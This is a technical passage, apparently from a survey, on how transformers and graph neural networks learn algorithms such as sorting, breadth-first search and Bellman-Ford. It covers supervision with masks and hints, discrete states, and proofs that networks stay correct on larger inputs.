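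Longer lists also contain more close values. Neighbours in the sorted order are about 28 apart on average in a list of 8 random numbers from this range, but about 2.5 apart in a list of 100. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) connect the two problems in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*: close values are rare at the training length, so a network can do well there without handling them reliably.

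### How the engine works

The engine is a transformer that updates its own mask. Each step has three parts:

1. The encoder reads the list, ignoring every number whose mask value is 1.
2. The decoder outputs the smallest visible number in binary, along with a pointer to its position. The pointer comes from the attention weights in the decoder's last layer. At test time, the engine sets the highest weight to 1 and the rest to 0.
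3. A small convolutional network combines the pointer with the current mask to produce the next mask.

The engine repeats these steps until the mask hides everything. The table shows the steps for the list [5, 2, 7], without the end marker that a real input also contains.

| Step | Mask | Visible numbers | Output | Pointer | Next mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | 5, 2, 7 | 2 | 010 | 010 |
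| 2 | 010 | 5, 7 | 5 | 100 | 110 |
| 3 | 110 | 7 | 7 | 001 | 111 |

The decoder starts from the same vector of zeros at every step, so it has no record of what it has already output. Only the mask keeps track of progress. If $b$ is the current mask and $p$ the pointer, the next mask is

$$\hat{b} = \sigma\big(F(C(N(b \,\|\, p)))\big)$$

where $\|$ joins the two vectors, $N$ normalises them, $C$ is the convolution, $F$ is a small network applied at each position, and $\sigma$ squeezes each result to between 0 and 1.

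The convolution takes each position and its two neighbours as input, and uses the same weights everywhere in the list. In selection sort, it has to learn that a position in the mask becomes 1 if it was already 1 or if the pointer is there. This rule is the same for a list of 8 and a list of 100. Yan and colleagues also tried computing the mask with a transformer that had numbered positions, but it often failed on positions beyond those in training.

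In merge sort, the engine uses neighbours to find the next number in each list. To merge the sorted lists [2, 5] and [3, 7], each followed by an end marker, it starts with the mask 011 011, where 1 hides an entry, so only 2 and 3 are visible. It outputs 2, hides it and uncovers 5, which changes the mask to 101 011. After it outputs 3, the mask is 101 101, and after 5 and 7 it is 110 110. The merge is complete when only the two end markers are visible. The engine learns to treat an end marker as infinity, so when one list runs out, it takes the remaining numbers from the other.

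### Why the attention stays sharp

The mask determines which numbers the network considers at each step, separately from what it computes with them. The plain transformer had to work out both at once. To produce the fourth output, it had to score the fourth-smallest number above every other number, including the three smaller ones, and the number that needed the highest score changed at every step. With a mask, the right answer is always the smallest visible number, so one scoring rule works at every step.

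Suppose that the score of a number $x$ is $-cx$ for some constant $c$, and that the numbers are all different. The second-smallest visible number then trails by at least $c$, the third by at least $2c$, and so on. The weight on the smallest is therefore

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c} + e^{-2c} + \cdots} = 1 - e^{-c}$$

With $c = 3$, the weight is at least 0.95 however many numbers are visible. Training can sharpen the attention by raising $c$ without changing the order of the scores. This is consistent with Yan and colleagues' observation that the masked network learned scores of much larger magnitude.

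Hiding used numbers also leaves the network fewer to attend to, but this can't be the main reason for the improvement, because at the first step on a list of 100, all 100 numbers are visible, over 12 times as many as in any training list.

The dispersion lemma still applies to the engine's softmax in principle, but whole numbers from 0 to 255 are an easy case. Distinct values always differ by at least 1, whereas the random priorities in the maximum-retrieval experiment got closer together as the sets grew. The training data may also have covered every comparison the engine would need. There are 32,640 pairs of different numbers in this range, and 20,000 lists of 8 contain 560,000 pairs, or about 17 for each possible pair. The longer lists therefore tested whether the engine could keep making comparisons among more numbers, but they didn't test whether it could distinguish values closer than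 any in training.

### Which quantities have targets

An engine trained to sort has two targets at each step, the number it should output and the next mask. In the second step of the example, these are 5 (00000101 in binary) and 110.

Yan and colleagues describe no separate loss on the pointer. But in selection sort, the mask target identifies the right pointer, because 010 and 110 differ only in the first position, where the 5 is. The pointer consists of attention weights, so the mask loss can train the attention directly if those soft weights feed into the convolution during training. The paper mentions switching to the single highest weight only at test time, which suggests that the soft weights are used during training.

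The engine therefore gets much the same information as a network with explicit attention targets, but it also has to use its pointer, because the pointer determines what the engine can read next. *Pointer Graph Networks* similarly supervises pointers that the network then uses, although its masks determine which pointers can change.

The yes-or-no mask also prevents small errors from accumulating. If the attention weight on the right number falls from 0.99 to 0.6, the hard pointer still points only to that number. Mylonas and Spyropoulos extend this idea by using discrete states for insertion sort.

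The output number is less protected against errors because the engine generates it bit by bit instead of copying it from the position it points to. It could point to 5 and output 4. Yan and colleagues report that most errors throughout their experiments were regenerated numbers that were slightly off.

### Results on up to 100 items

Yan and colleagues combined several engines to run Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. The algorithm repeatedly selects the unvisited node nearest the source and checks whether going through that node shortens the path to any of its neighbours. In the four-node graph from the first section, an engine trained to find minimums selects a, at distance 1. Another engine adds 2, the length of the edge from a to b, to get 3. The minimum engine then compares 3 with b's current distance of 4 and keeps 3. Prim's algorithm for minimum spanning trees needs only minimums,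 so it can reuse the engine trained for sorting.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of engines trained on examples of size 8. For the last two rows, Yan and colleagues trained the engines on recorded runs of the graph algorithms on Erdős–Rényi graphs and tested them on four families of graph.

| Task | 25 items | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection sort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
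| Merge sort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shortest paths | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Minimum spanning trees | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shortest paths, trained on graph runs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.91 |
| Spanning trees, trained on graph runs | 100 | 99 | 93 | 92 |

Not all the shortest-path scores were perfect. They were 99.99% at 92 nodes and 99.98% at 97, or about one and two wrong paths among more than 9,000. The spanning-tree scores are stricter because a tree counts as correct only if all of it is right. Yan and colleagues ran the evaluation once, with 100 graphs at each size, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% of graphs.

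Engines trained on sorting and addition also scored 100% on the four graph families, higher than engines trained on the graph algorithms themselves. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a difference between the training and test data. A narrow task such as finding a minimum may be easier to cover thoroughly in training than the mix of numbers that arises in one kind of graph.

These results look far better than those of the 2019 neural executor, which predicted 90% of the predecessors correctly for Prim's algorithm on 100 nodes. But a reviewer of the paper by Yan and colleagues pointed out that the two experiments differed in too many ways to tell what caused the gap. The 2019 network trained on larger graphs, with 20 nodes, but it also had to carry out the whole algorithm itself.

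### Numbers in binary

Most networks with a fixed vocabulary of numbers learn a separate vector for each one. The engine learns a vector $v_i$ for each binary digit instead, and adds up the vectors of the digits that are 1:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i} x_i v_i$$

The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its vector is $v_0 + v_2$. Eight learned vectors are enough to represent all 256 numbers, and a number that never appears in training still gets a vector built from those eight.

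To test this, Yan and colleagues trained engines to add while holding out some of the 256 numbers at random.

| Numbers used in training | 256 | 224 | 192 | 128 | 89 | 76 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition accuracy (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.00 | 96.53 |

The engine was still 96.53% accurate after training on only a quarter of the numbers. When it trained on all the numbers, it was also perfect on pairs it had not seen, and a version for multiplication reached 100% accuracy with 12-bit numbers.

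The random choice matters because it leaves training examples of every binary digit. If the training numbers had been 0 to 63, the digits worth 64 and 128 would always have been 0, and the engine could not have learned their vectors. The experiment shows that the engine can fill gaps within a range, but not that it can add numbers larger than any in training.

Yan and colleagues also plotted the learned vectors and found the held-out numbers in their logical places among the others. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy scores, because the formula guarantees much of the pattern. For example, the steps from 4 to 5 and from 6 to 7 are always the same, since both add $v_0$.

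The evidence that binary representations help with sorting is mixed. Removing binary inputs from the improved plain transformer lowered its accuracy on 8 numbers from 99.00% to 89.56%. Binary outputs helped the unmodified transformer, but the improved one sorted better when it chose its output from a list of 256 possible numbers.

Researchers have since used binary encodings in language models. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) represents each number as one token, using the 64-bit format that computers commonly use to store decimals. The model predicts each bit separately and rounds it to 0 or 1, which removes small errors in the prediction.

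### When mask supervision hurt

In the appendix, Yan and colleagues report that supervising the mask of a plain transformer made it generalise worse on selection sort. They explain that the model can overfit the mask during training. This seems to contradict the rest of the paper, where a supervised mask is key to success.

The evidence for this finding is a single chart and a two-sentence explanation. The paper doesn't test experimentally whether overfitting was the cause. The chart's caption refers to transformers "w/o mask supervision", which normally means "without" but is probably short for "with or without" here, because the text compares training with and without it.

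The two results are compatible because the engine and the plain transformer use the masks differently. In the main comparison, the plain transformer had the true masks during training but not at test time, so it could learn to rely on them. The engine doesn't get the true masks at test time either, but it computes its own with a rule that works at every position. A plain transformer that never had masks also sorted long lists poorly.

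The ablation is therefore evidence against adding mask targets to a network that can't reliably produce masks on longer inputs. It doesn't measure what the targets contribute to the engine itself, which would require an engine trained without a mask loss or one with a hand-written mask update. In selection sort, a programmer could write that update in one line, and the engine would then need to learn only how to find a minimum. Having the right mask at every step may matter more than learning to predict it.

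### How much of the algorithm people supplied

Yan and colleagues wrote the programs that put the algorithms together, so the engines did not learn this step. These programs determine when to call each engine, pass results from one to the next and store the answers. In merge sort, an ordinary program divides the list into parts, and the engine learns only to merge them. The researchers also trained the engines separately, so training could not use a mistake in the final answer to correct an earlier engine.

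Another reviewer of the work by Yan and colleagues therefore saw its main contribution as learning the subroutines, not solving the complete algorithms. This is a fair reading of the graph results. Once the minimum and addition engines are almost perfect, the program around them guarantees that the whole algorithm is too, provided every number stays within the range the engines can handle. In the graph experiments, Yan and colleagues chose edge lengths that kept all totals within 8 bits.

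The first reviewer objected that the method requires already knowing the algorithm, which makes learning it unnecessary. This objection applies to all training with hints. These experiments don't test the usual reply, that a neural version of the algorithm could work with raw data, because every input is already a clean binary number.

### Sorting longer lists without a mask

In 2020, Yan and colleagues concluded that standard changes to the transformer were unlikely to keep its attention sharp on longer lists. Gatmiry and colleagues have since found that a plain transformer can sometimes sort much longer lists without any mask targets. They trained small transformers with two attention layers on lists of 16 different numbers, using only the next number as the target at each step. All the networks they compared sorted lists of 16 perfectly, but only some could sort longer ones.

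Whether a network could sort longer lists depended on its random weights at the start of training. Some networks sorted using only their first attention layer, and these failed on longer lists. Even at short lengths, they couldn't sort consecutive whole numbers, such as 41 to 56 in a random order. Networks that used both layers could sort these, and they sorted longer lists almost perfectly.

In the networks that used both layers, the first layer can give the second a rough upper limit for the next number. If the last output was 250 and the limit is 270, the second layer mainly has to search between those values. The limit works somewhat like a mask, but the network learned to use it without being shown which numbers to ignore.

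Gatmiry and colleagues could also control which method a network learned by changing the scale of its starting weights. When the scale was the same in both layers, 26% of the networks learned to use both layers. Raising the second layer's scale from 0.010 to 0.013 increased the share to 100%, while raising the first layer's scale to 0.012 reduced it to zero. A plain transformer's failure on long lists can therefore depend on its starting weights, not just on the architecture or the missing mask.

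The lists contained no repeated numbers, which makes it easier to sort them without a mask. The network can ignore every number less than or equal to the last one it output. If a list contained two 5s, that rule would skip the second one, whereas a mask can hide one 5 and leave the other visible.

Networks that used both layers also lost their advantage when the task was only to find the smallest number, which the sorting engine does at each step. They did worse on longer lists than networks that relied on one layer, because they tended to fail when many numbers were close to the minimum.

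## Can a supervised network be made correct at every size?

A supervised network can be made correct at every size for some algorithms. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks on graphs of at most 16 nodes and then checked every kind of step the networks could take, which proves that those steps are correct on graphs of any size. Their method supervises the algorithm's states, but it also restricts what the network can compute. The restriction matters because a network trained on an algorithm's steps doesn't necessarily follow them.

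### Sorting without following the steps

Insertion sort works through a list from left to right and moves each number into its place among those already sorted. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the official CLRS baseline on this algorithm and examined it on lists of 16 numbers, for which the algorithm's recorded run has 15 steps. Over 1,000 training updates, the loss on the final answer fell quickly, but the loss on the hints barely fell, and the accuracy of the hint they tracked stayed low.

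They then applied the decoder that normally produces the final answer to the network's node vectors after each step. The vectors already decoded to the sorted list for 5 of 64 inputs after step two, 13 after step three, 32 after step four and 52 after step ten. Insertion sort itself finished five of the 64 lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15.

The baseline's architecture allows a shortcut. All the numbers exchange messages at every step, and the answer consists of a pointer from each number to the one before it in sorted order. The network could therefore find the largest value below each number directly, without inserting anything. Mylonas and Spyropoulos don't identify the procedure the network used, and the decoder was applied to vectors from steps where it is not normally used. But a network that has the answer ten steps early is not running insertion sort, so the proof that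 insertion sort works on any list doesn't apply to it. A shortcut based on direct comparison would also have to separate closer and closer values as lists grew.

### States, numbers and commands

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova prevent this kind of shortcut by limiting what the network can store. Every node and edge is in one of a few states. At each step the network computes new vectors, uses them to score the possible states, and keeps only the best-scoring state for each node and edge. During training, a softmax with added random noise replaces this all-or-nothing choice. Its temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01, so the choices gradually become close to all-or-nothing.

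The network also uses hard attention, which avoids dispersion and limits the messages a node can receive to a short list.

Edge lengths, distances and node numbers can take any value, so a few states can't represent them. The network stores these numbers separately from its vectors. Ordinary code finds the smallest or largest number among the edges leading into a node and puts a yes-or-no mark on the edge that has it. The attention head can use the mark, but not the number itself, to choose between neighbours. The code has to compare only neighbours in the same state, because the smallest number overall may belong to a node that the algorithm should ignore.

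Some algorithms also have to change their numbers. The network does this with three commands, each of which its states switch on or off. For the number $s_i$ on node $i$ and the number $s_{ij}$ on the edge from $i$ to $j$, the updates are

$$s_i' = \text{inc}(x_i) + \text{keep}(x_i)\,s_i + \sum_{j}\text{push}(e_{ji})\,s_{ji}$$

$$s_{ij}' = \text{inc}(e_{ij}) + \text{keep}(e_{ij})\,s_{ij} + \text{push}(x_i)\,s_i$$

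where $x_i$ and $e_{ij}$ are the states of the node and the edge. Each command equals 0 or 1. The command inc adds one, keep retains the old number, and push sends a number from a node to its edges or from an edge to a node.

In the four-node graph from the first section, node a has distance 1 and the edge from a to b has length 2. If a pushes its distance and the edge keeps its length, the edge holds 3. If the edge then pushes that number to b, and b doesn't keep its old distance of 4, b holds 3 as well. The network only has to learn when to give each command. The addition is ordinary computer arithmetic, so it avoids the small errors that build up when a network predicts distances itself.

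### A transition table for breadth-first search

Breadth-first search needs only two node states, Discovered and NotDiscovered, and two edge states, Pointer and NotAPointer. At the start, only the source is discovered. In the CLRS version, a node's parent is the neighbour with the smallest index in the previous layer. The table follows Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's example and lists every combination.

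| Node's state | State of the node it reads | Node's next state | Edge it read along |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotDiscovered | Discovered | Discovered | Becomes Pointer |
| NotDiscovered | NotDiscovered | NotDiscovered | No change |
| Discovered | Discovered | Discovered | No change |
| Discovered | NotDiscovered | Discovered | No change |

The attention head needs one rule: an undiscovered node reads its discovered neighbour with the smallest index, if it has one. On the four-node graph, a and b read s in step one and become discovered. Node c stays undiscovered because its only neighbour, b, was undiscovered when the step began. In step two, c reads b and the search is complete.

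A node in a larger graph might have a thousand neighbours, but it still reads only one of them. That neighbour is either discovered or not, so the same four rows cover this node too.

### Perfect scores on graphs of 1,600 nodes

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tested the method on the six SALSA-CLRS problems. Training took 1,000 updates per problem and less than an hour on one graphics processor. Messages travelled along the real edges of each graph and through one extra node connected to all the others.

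Averaged over five training runs, the networks scored 100% in both node-level and graph-level accuracy on every problem, on test graphs of 16, 80, 160, 800 and 1,600 nodes. Eccentricity has only a graph-level score because it has one answer per graph. A single processor trained on all six problems together also scored 100%.

The researchers trained with teacher forcing, which Ibarz and colleagues had dropped because it made training differ from testing. Discrete states remove most of that difference. When the network predicts a state correctly, that state is identical to the true one, so the next step starts from the same input at test time as in training.

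### What the training did and didn't supervise

The training loss covered the algorithm's states, its numbers and the final answer, but not attention or the commands. A network can therefore learn attention that works at every size without any loss on the attention.

However, the state targets contain much of the same information. If the edge from s to b should become a Pointer, that target identifies s as the node b should read. A separate attention target would therefore add little for breadth-first search.

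Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also trained a version without discrete states. It had the same supervision but did no better than the older baseline networks on any of the problems, though the paper gives no scores for this version. They couldn't test discrete states without a separate store for numbers, because reducing a distance to one of a few states would destroy its value.

### Proving correctness by checking every transition

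Because the network's steps reduce to a finite table, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check their trained networks by hand. The argument runs as follows.

1. A neighbour's attention score depends only on the states of the two nodes and the edge between them, plus the yes-or-no mark. There are finitely many such combinations, so the researchers can list all the scores and confirm that the right kind of neighbour always comes out on top.
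2. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the message it reads. They can run the network once on each combination and compare the result with the algorithm. The same goes for edges and for the commands that change numbers.
3. At the start of a run, the network's states match the algorithm's. If they match at one step, the first two checks guarantee that they match at the next. They therefore match at every step, on every graph, and the algorithm's own proof does the rest.

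For breadth-first search, the attention check has to show that an undiscovered node gives any discovered neighbour a higher score than any undiscovered one. It must also show that the mark raises a neighbour's score and so breaks ties between neighbours in the same state. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova confirmed that their trained networks use the marks this way.

The argument would fail with softmax, because each node would receive a blend of messages that is not in the table. The blend would also depend on the number of neighbours, so no finite set of checks could cover every case.

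The proof applies to one set of trained weights. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova can't guarantee that training will produce a network that passes, although they found the method robust to changes in its settings. The check makes a failing network easy to identify before anyone uses it, whereas testing on a set of graphs can miss errors.

### What the method leaves out

The network has no stopping rule. In the experiments it ran for exactly as many steps as the real algorithm had taken, so the researchers had to know that number in advance. This matters little for breadth-first search, because applying the table changes nothing once every reachable node is discovered, so running one step per node is always safe. Other algorithms may need an explicit finishing state.

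Hard attention also rules out some operations. A node that reads one neighbour at a time can't average all its neighbours in a single step, as ordinary attention can. Some CLRS-30 algorithms have steps the current design can't express, because they need states for the whole graph, computations over pairs of nodes, or interactions between different kinds of number. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova expect that extra components could handle these, but they tested only the six problems.

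The method also depends heavily on hints. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained discrete networks on breadth-first search with a loss only on the final answer, no network reached a perfect validation score, even though they searched over training sizes, numbers of states, temperature schedules and training lengths.

The best of these networks tended to use their $k$ node states to label nodes by distance from the source, and most of their correct pointers were within the first $k$ layers. Beyond that they had no labels left. Such a network with ten states could look perfect on small random graphs, where few nodes are more than ten edges from the source, and then fail on a long chain.

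Two node states and two edge states are enough for breadth-first search but too few to store a count. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that if a network with this few states scores perfectly on varied validation graphs, it must have learned a rule that works at any size, so they recommend using as few states as possible. But they didn't find such a network in their searches, so for now the hints specify what the states should mean.

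### Insertion sort with discrete states

Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the same ideas to the algorithm that the CLRS baseline failed to follow. Their network arranges the list as a chain in which each position exchanges messages only with its neighbours, so it cannot compare a number with the whole list at once.

Each position has one of six states. The states i and k mark the two neighbours being compared, and k holds the number being inserted. The state j marks where that number started, and next_j marks the position of the number to be inserted next. A fifth state marks a position that is both j and k, and the sixth marks an inactive position. The table shows the states as the network inserts 3 into a list that begins 2, 5.

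| Step | Values | States | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 3, 7 | inactive, i, j and k, next_j | 5 > 3, so swap |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | i, k, j, next_j | 2 < 3, so stop |
| 3 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | inactive, inactive, i, j and k | 5 < 7, so stop |

As in the graph networks, ordinary code compares the numbers, and the network learns what to do with the result. It controls the swaps through a gate $g_{mv}$ on each directed edge, which determines whether position $v$ takes the number held by its neighbour $m$:

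$$s_v' = \sum_m g_{mv}\,s_m + \Big(1 - \sum_m g_{mv}\Big)s_v$$

When both gates between 5 and 3 are 1, the two numbers swap positions, and when all the gates are 0, nothing moves. The gates can take values between 0 and 1 during training, but at test time they are always 0 or 1.

The difficult part is ending an insertion. In step two, the comparison between 2 and 3 ends the current insertion, and that result must reach the position holding 7. In a longer list, the comparison might be a dozen positions away. Mylonas and Spyropoulos added a virtual node that reads from all the edges and broadcasts a summary to every position. They trained it with an extra yes-or-no target for whether the current insertion continues.

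The network trained on lists of 16 numbers and then ran on its own predictions. The table shows the percentage of lists it sorted correctly.

| Training | 16 numbers | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets for states and numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus the stop-or-continue target | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the extra target, every intermediate state was also correct, so the network was following insertion sort. Without it, the network couldn't sort even at the training length. Mylonas and Spyropoulos had expected the extra target to be unnecessary, because the virtual node had access to all the information it needed and the loss penalises the wrong states that a wrong summary would cause.

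The penalty for errors about when to end an insertion may have been too weak. A random list of 16 numbers needs 60 swaps on average but only 15 insertions, so roughly four steps in five continue the current insertion. Most positions are also inactive at any given step. A network that never ended an insertion would get most of its state targets right and still sort almost nothing. A separate target gives the decision to end an insertion its own loss term, since that decision has little effect on the other terms.

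Unlike the networks of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, this one has not been proved correct at every size. Its virtual node uses softmax over all the directed edges of the chain, which number 30 for a list of 16 and 254 for a list of 128. The attention scores depend only on states and comparison results, so they stay within a fixed range and the dispersion lemma applies. The network still scores perfectly on lists of 128 numbers, but dispersion could cause errors on much longer ones. Hard attention in the virtual node should remove this particular limit.

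The design also builds in much knowledge about insertion sort, including the chain, the comparisons, the six states and the extra target. Mylonas and Spyropoulos present this as a trade-off in which more reliability requires people to supply more of the solution.

### When a good fit on small graphs guarantees Bellman-Ford

Checking transitions proves a network correct after training. Researchers can also prove before training that any network that fits certain small graphs well enough must be correct on larger ones. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for Bellman-Ford in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, using a GNN in which each node takes the minimum over its neighbours' messages.

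Their simplest example has only five adjustable numbers, $p$, $q$, $b$, $r$ and $c$. From a neighbour's distance $d_u$ and the edge length $w_{uv}$, it computes

$$h_v = \sigma\Big(r\,\min_u \sigma(p\,d_u + q\,w_{uv} + b) + c\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. This is exactly one Bellman-Ford step whenever $rp = rq = 1$ and $rb + c = 0$, for example with $p = q = 2$, $r = 0.5$ and $b = c = 0$. Nerem and colleagues trained on eight paths of one or two edges. If every output on those paths is within $\epsilon/20$ of the right answer, then on any graph of any size the output for a node at true distance $d$ lies between $(1-\epsilon)d - \epsilon$ and $(1+\epsilon)d + \epsilon$.

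Eight tiny graphs are enough because the network can only take the minimum of a linear formula, and a few examples determine the formula's coefficients.

A realistic network has far more weights and many more ways to fit a small training set. Nerem and colleagues deal with this by adding a penalty for every weight that isn't zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{error} + \eta\,\|\theta\|_0$$

Here $\|\theta\|_0$ is the number of non-zero weights and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the GNN has $L$ rounds of message passing, its internal functions have $m$ layers each, and it must carry out $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford. The proof shows that $mL + mK + K$ non-zero weights are enough to carry out these steps perfectly, and that no network with fewer can fit the training graphs. With $m = L = K = 2$, the minimum is ten weights.

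A network close to the lowest possible loss must therefore have exactly this many non-zero weights, in a pattern that reduces each step to a scaled minimum over neighbours. The training graphs then force the scales to be nearly right. If the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum and the training graphs contain $M$ reachable nodes in total, each $K$-step distance the network computes has a relative error of at most $M\epsilon$, on every graph.

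The theorem assumes that the training set includes particular small graphs, most of them paths, and that no edge length is negative. Both $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ must be below limits that shrink as the network and training set grow. Most importantly, training has to get close to the lowest possible loss, and the theorem doesn't show that it will. Gradient descent can't minimise this loss directly, because the loss includes the number of non-zero weights, which changes in jumps.

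In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues therefore penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values (an L1 penalty). They trained a GNN on two steps of Bellman-Ford and tested it on sparse random graphs. They also ran the trained network three times in a row to get six steps. The table shows the average relative error in the distances.

| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, L1 penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, L1 penalty |
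|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

With two steps, the error hardly changes with graph size, even without the penalty. Taking the minimum over neighbours seems to be enough to keep it stable. The penalty makes the error smaller and stops it from growing when the network runs repeatedly. The penalty made a larger difference on a test set that included complete graphs and dense random ones, where the error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without.

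Repetition matters because the theorem covers any number of nodes but only $K$ steps. Nerem and colleagues wrote in their 2025 abstract that the trained GNNs exactly implement Bellman-Ford, while their 2026 abstract specifies $K$ steps of it. To find a shortest path with 1,000 edges, a two-step network must run 500 times. If each run can add a relative error of 0.1%, the total error could reach 65% in the worst case. The experiments show no such growth over three runs, but a chain of exact discrete steps would have no error to accumulate.

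The supervision here is also lighter than full hints, though it still covers some intermediate states. The loss applies only to the distances after $K$ steps, with no targets for attention or for what happens between the steps. But on a graph that needs many more than $K$ steps, those distances are an intermediate state of the algorithm, and some training examples start partway through a run.

### Which algorithms the guarantee extends to

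*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the jumping penalty with one that gradient descent can use, and uses fewer training graphs. In the table, $x$ is a true $K$-step distance.

| | Nerem and colleagues | Wittig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training graphs | A small set, mostly paths | $K + 1$ paths |
| Penalty | Number of non-zero weights | Weighted sum of absolute weights |
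| Rounds of message passing | $K$ or more | Exactly $K$ |
| Largest error, for a loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum | $M\epsilon x$ | $\epsilon(x + 1)$ |

The newer theorem also has limitations. Each node can receive only a single number from its neighbours in each round, and both the penalty and the edge lengths in the training set grow exponentially with $K$. The input must also mark the source node. Wittig and colleagues prove that without this mark, no standard GNN can compute shortest-path distances, however it is trained. In their experiments, networks with the mark had a test error of about 0.003 on 64-node graphs, compared with 0.84 to 0.97 for networks without it.

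They also prove a more general result that isn't specific to Bellman-Ford. Let $A$ be the algorithm and $f$ the trained network, and suppose that every possible input $x$ is close to some training input $x_i$. Then

$$|f(x) - A(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - A(x_i)| + |A(x_i) - A(x)|$$

The middle term is the training error. The other two are small if the network $f$ and the algorithm both give similar outputs for similar inputs. A penalty on the network's weights enforces this for $f$. A finite training set can then guarantee a small error on every graph, provided that it can include an input close to each one, even graphs far larger than any in the set.

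Wittig and colleagues show that a supervised network can be made correct at every size if it takes the mean, maximum or minimum of a node's messages. Their argument fails for networks that sum the messages. Such a network can count a node's neighbours, and this count rises by one with each node added to a complete graph. If similar inputs must give similar outputs, no two complete graphs of different sizes can be very close, so no finite training set comes close to them all. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which sums generalised badly, but it doesn't prove that a network with sums can never learn an algorithm.

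The general theorem again fixes the number of steps. This is no real restriction for PageRank, which scores web pages by the links between them, because each step reduces the remaining error by a constant factor. With the usual factor of 0.85, 29 steps bring the error below 0.01 on a graph of any size. A fixed number of steps does limit shortest-path computations, because a shortest path in a graph of n nodes can have up to n − 1 edges. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable training set exists, and finding it may take a great deal of computation. For Bellman-Ford, the proof gives the training graphs explicitly.

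Wittig and colleagues don't prove that gradient descent finds the right weights either. It did well in their experiments, with test errors that didn't rise between 64 and 1,024 nodes, though only for two or three steps of Bellman-Ford. Their penalty worked slightly better than an ordinary L1 penalty.

### Learning an algorithm's instructions exactly

*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that covers training. It proves that a GNN can learn to run breadth-first search, depth-first search, Bellman-Ford and many other algorithms without error, with a probability as close to one as desired. The training data are the algorithm's instructions, not graphs. The instructions are written as pairs of bit patterns, where the second pattern is the output when a certain part of a node's memory contains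 the first.

Several small networks, each with different starting weights, learn these pairs. At test time, every node averages the networks' predictions, rounds each bit to 0 or 1, and then adds up the message bits from its neighbours. Adding could scramble the messages, so any two nodes that share a neighbour write in different slots. If no node has more than $D$ neighbours, at most $D^2$ other nodes lie within two edges of any node, so $D^2 + 1$ slots are always enough.

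The rounding has to come before the addition. In a test on complete graphs of 3 to 15 nodes, the full design relayed every message correctly at every size. When rounding came after the addition or was left out, accuracy fell as the graphs grew. Rounding first gives the same protection as the discrete states in the networks of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, who get it by training on recorded runs and checking the result afterwards.

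The proof depends on demanding conditions. It treats the small networks as infinitely wide, which makes their training mathematically predictable. It also limits how many neighbours each node can have and, for most of the algorithms, how many nodes the graph can have. Breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford give every node its own number, so with $l$ bits of precision they can handle at most $2^l - 1$ nodes, or about a million with 20 bits. Only message flooding, in which nodes pass on a message until all of them have it, works on graphs of unlimited size.

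Flooding is also the only algorithm that Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues could feasibly run with trained networks, although they checked that the instructions for the others are correct. On trees of seven nodes, accuracy reached 100% once the group of networks was large enough. The theory requires thousands of networks even when messages have fewer than ten bits or nodes have fewer than ten neighbours, but fewer were enough in practice.

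## Can a network reach larger inputs without this supervision?

The networks with the highest average scores on CLRS-30 now train only on final answers, with no targets for attention or intermediate states. Their designs make up for some of the missing information, for example by storing a vector for every pair of items or by comparing numbers exactly.

### The case against hints

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, raise several objections to hints. Someone has to design them for each algorithm, and a network can follow them only if it can compute each hint from the previous one in a single step. The best hints may therefore differ between architectures. Hints also record small steps done one at a time, whereas a GNN updates all its nodes at once.

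Two networks were trained on insertion sort, one with hints and one without, and then run on lists of 64 numbers. After every step, each network's pointers were decoded to measure how many already matched its own final answer. In the network trained without hints, almost all the pointers reached their final values in the first few steps, while in the other they settled more gradually, in an order closer to insertion sort's own.

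The hint-trained network had also failed to learn how the hints relate to the answer. One of insertion sort's hints is the current order of the list, which is the answer by the end of the run, but the pointers the network predicted as hints matched its final answer poorly. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova conclude that a network may learn the hints as a separate task, which would do little to improve its answer.

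This evidence comes from a single sorting algorithm, and sorting is unusually easy to do in parallel. Depth-first search is hard to parallelise, so a network has less to gain from departing from the algorithm's original steps.

### Removing only the loss

Earlier comparisons between training with and without hints changed the network's computation as well as its loss. A standard executor feeds its predicted hints back into the next step, which works like an extra round of message passing, and training without hints removed this feedback too. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept the feedback but applied no loss to it. Their network decodes one value for every pair of nodes and feeds it back, and training on the final answer determines what that value represents.

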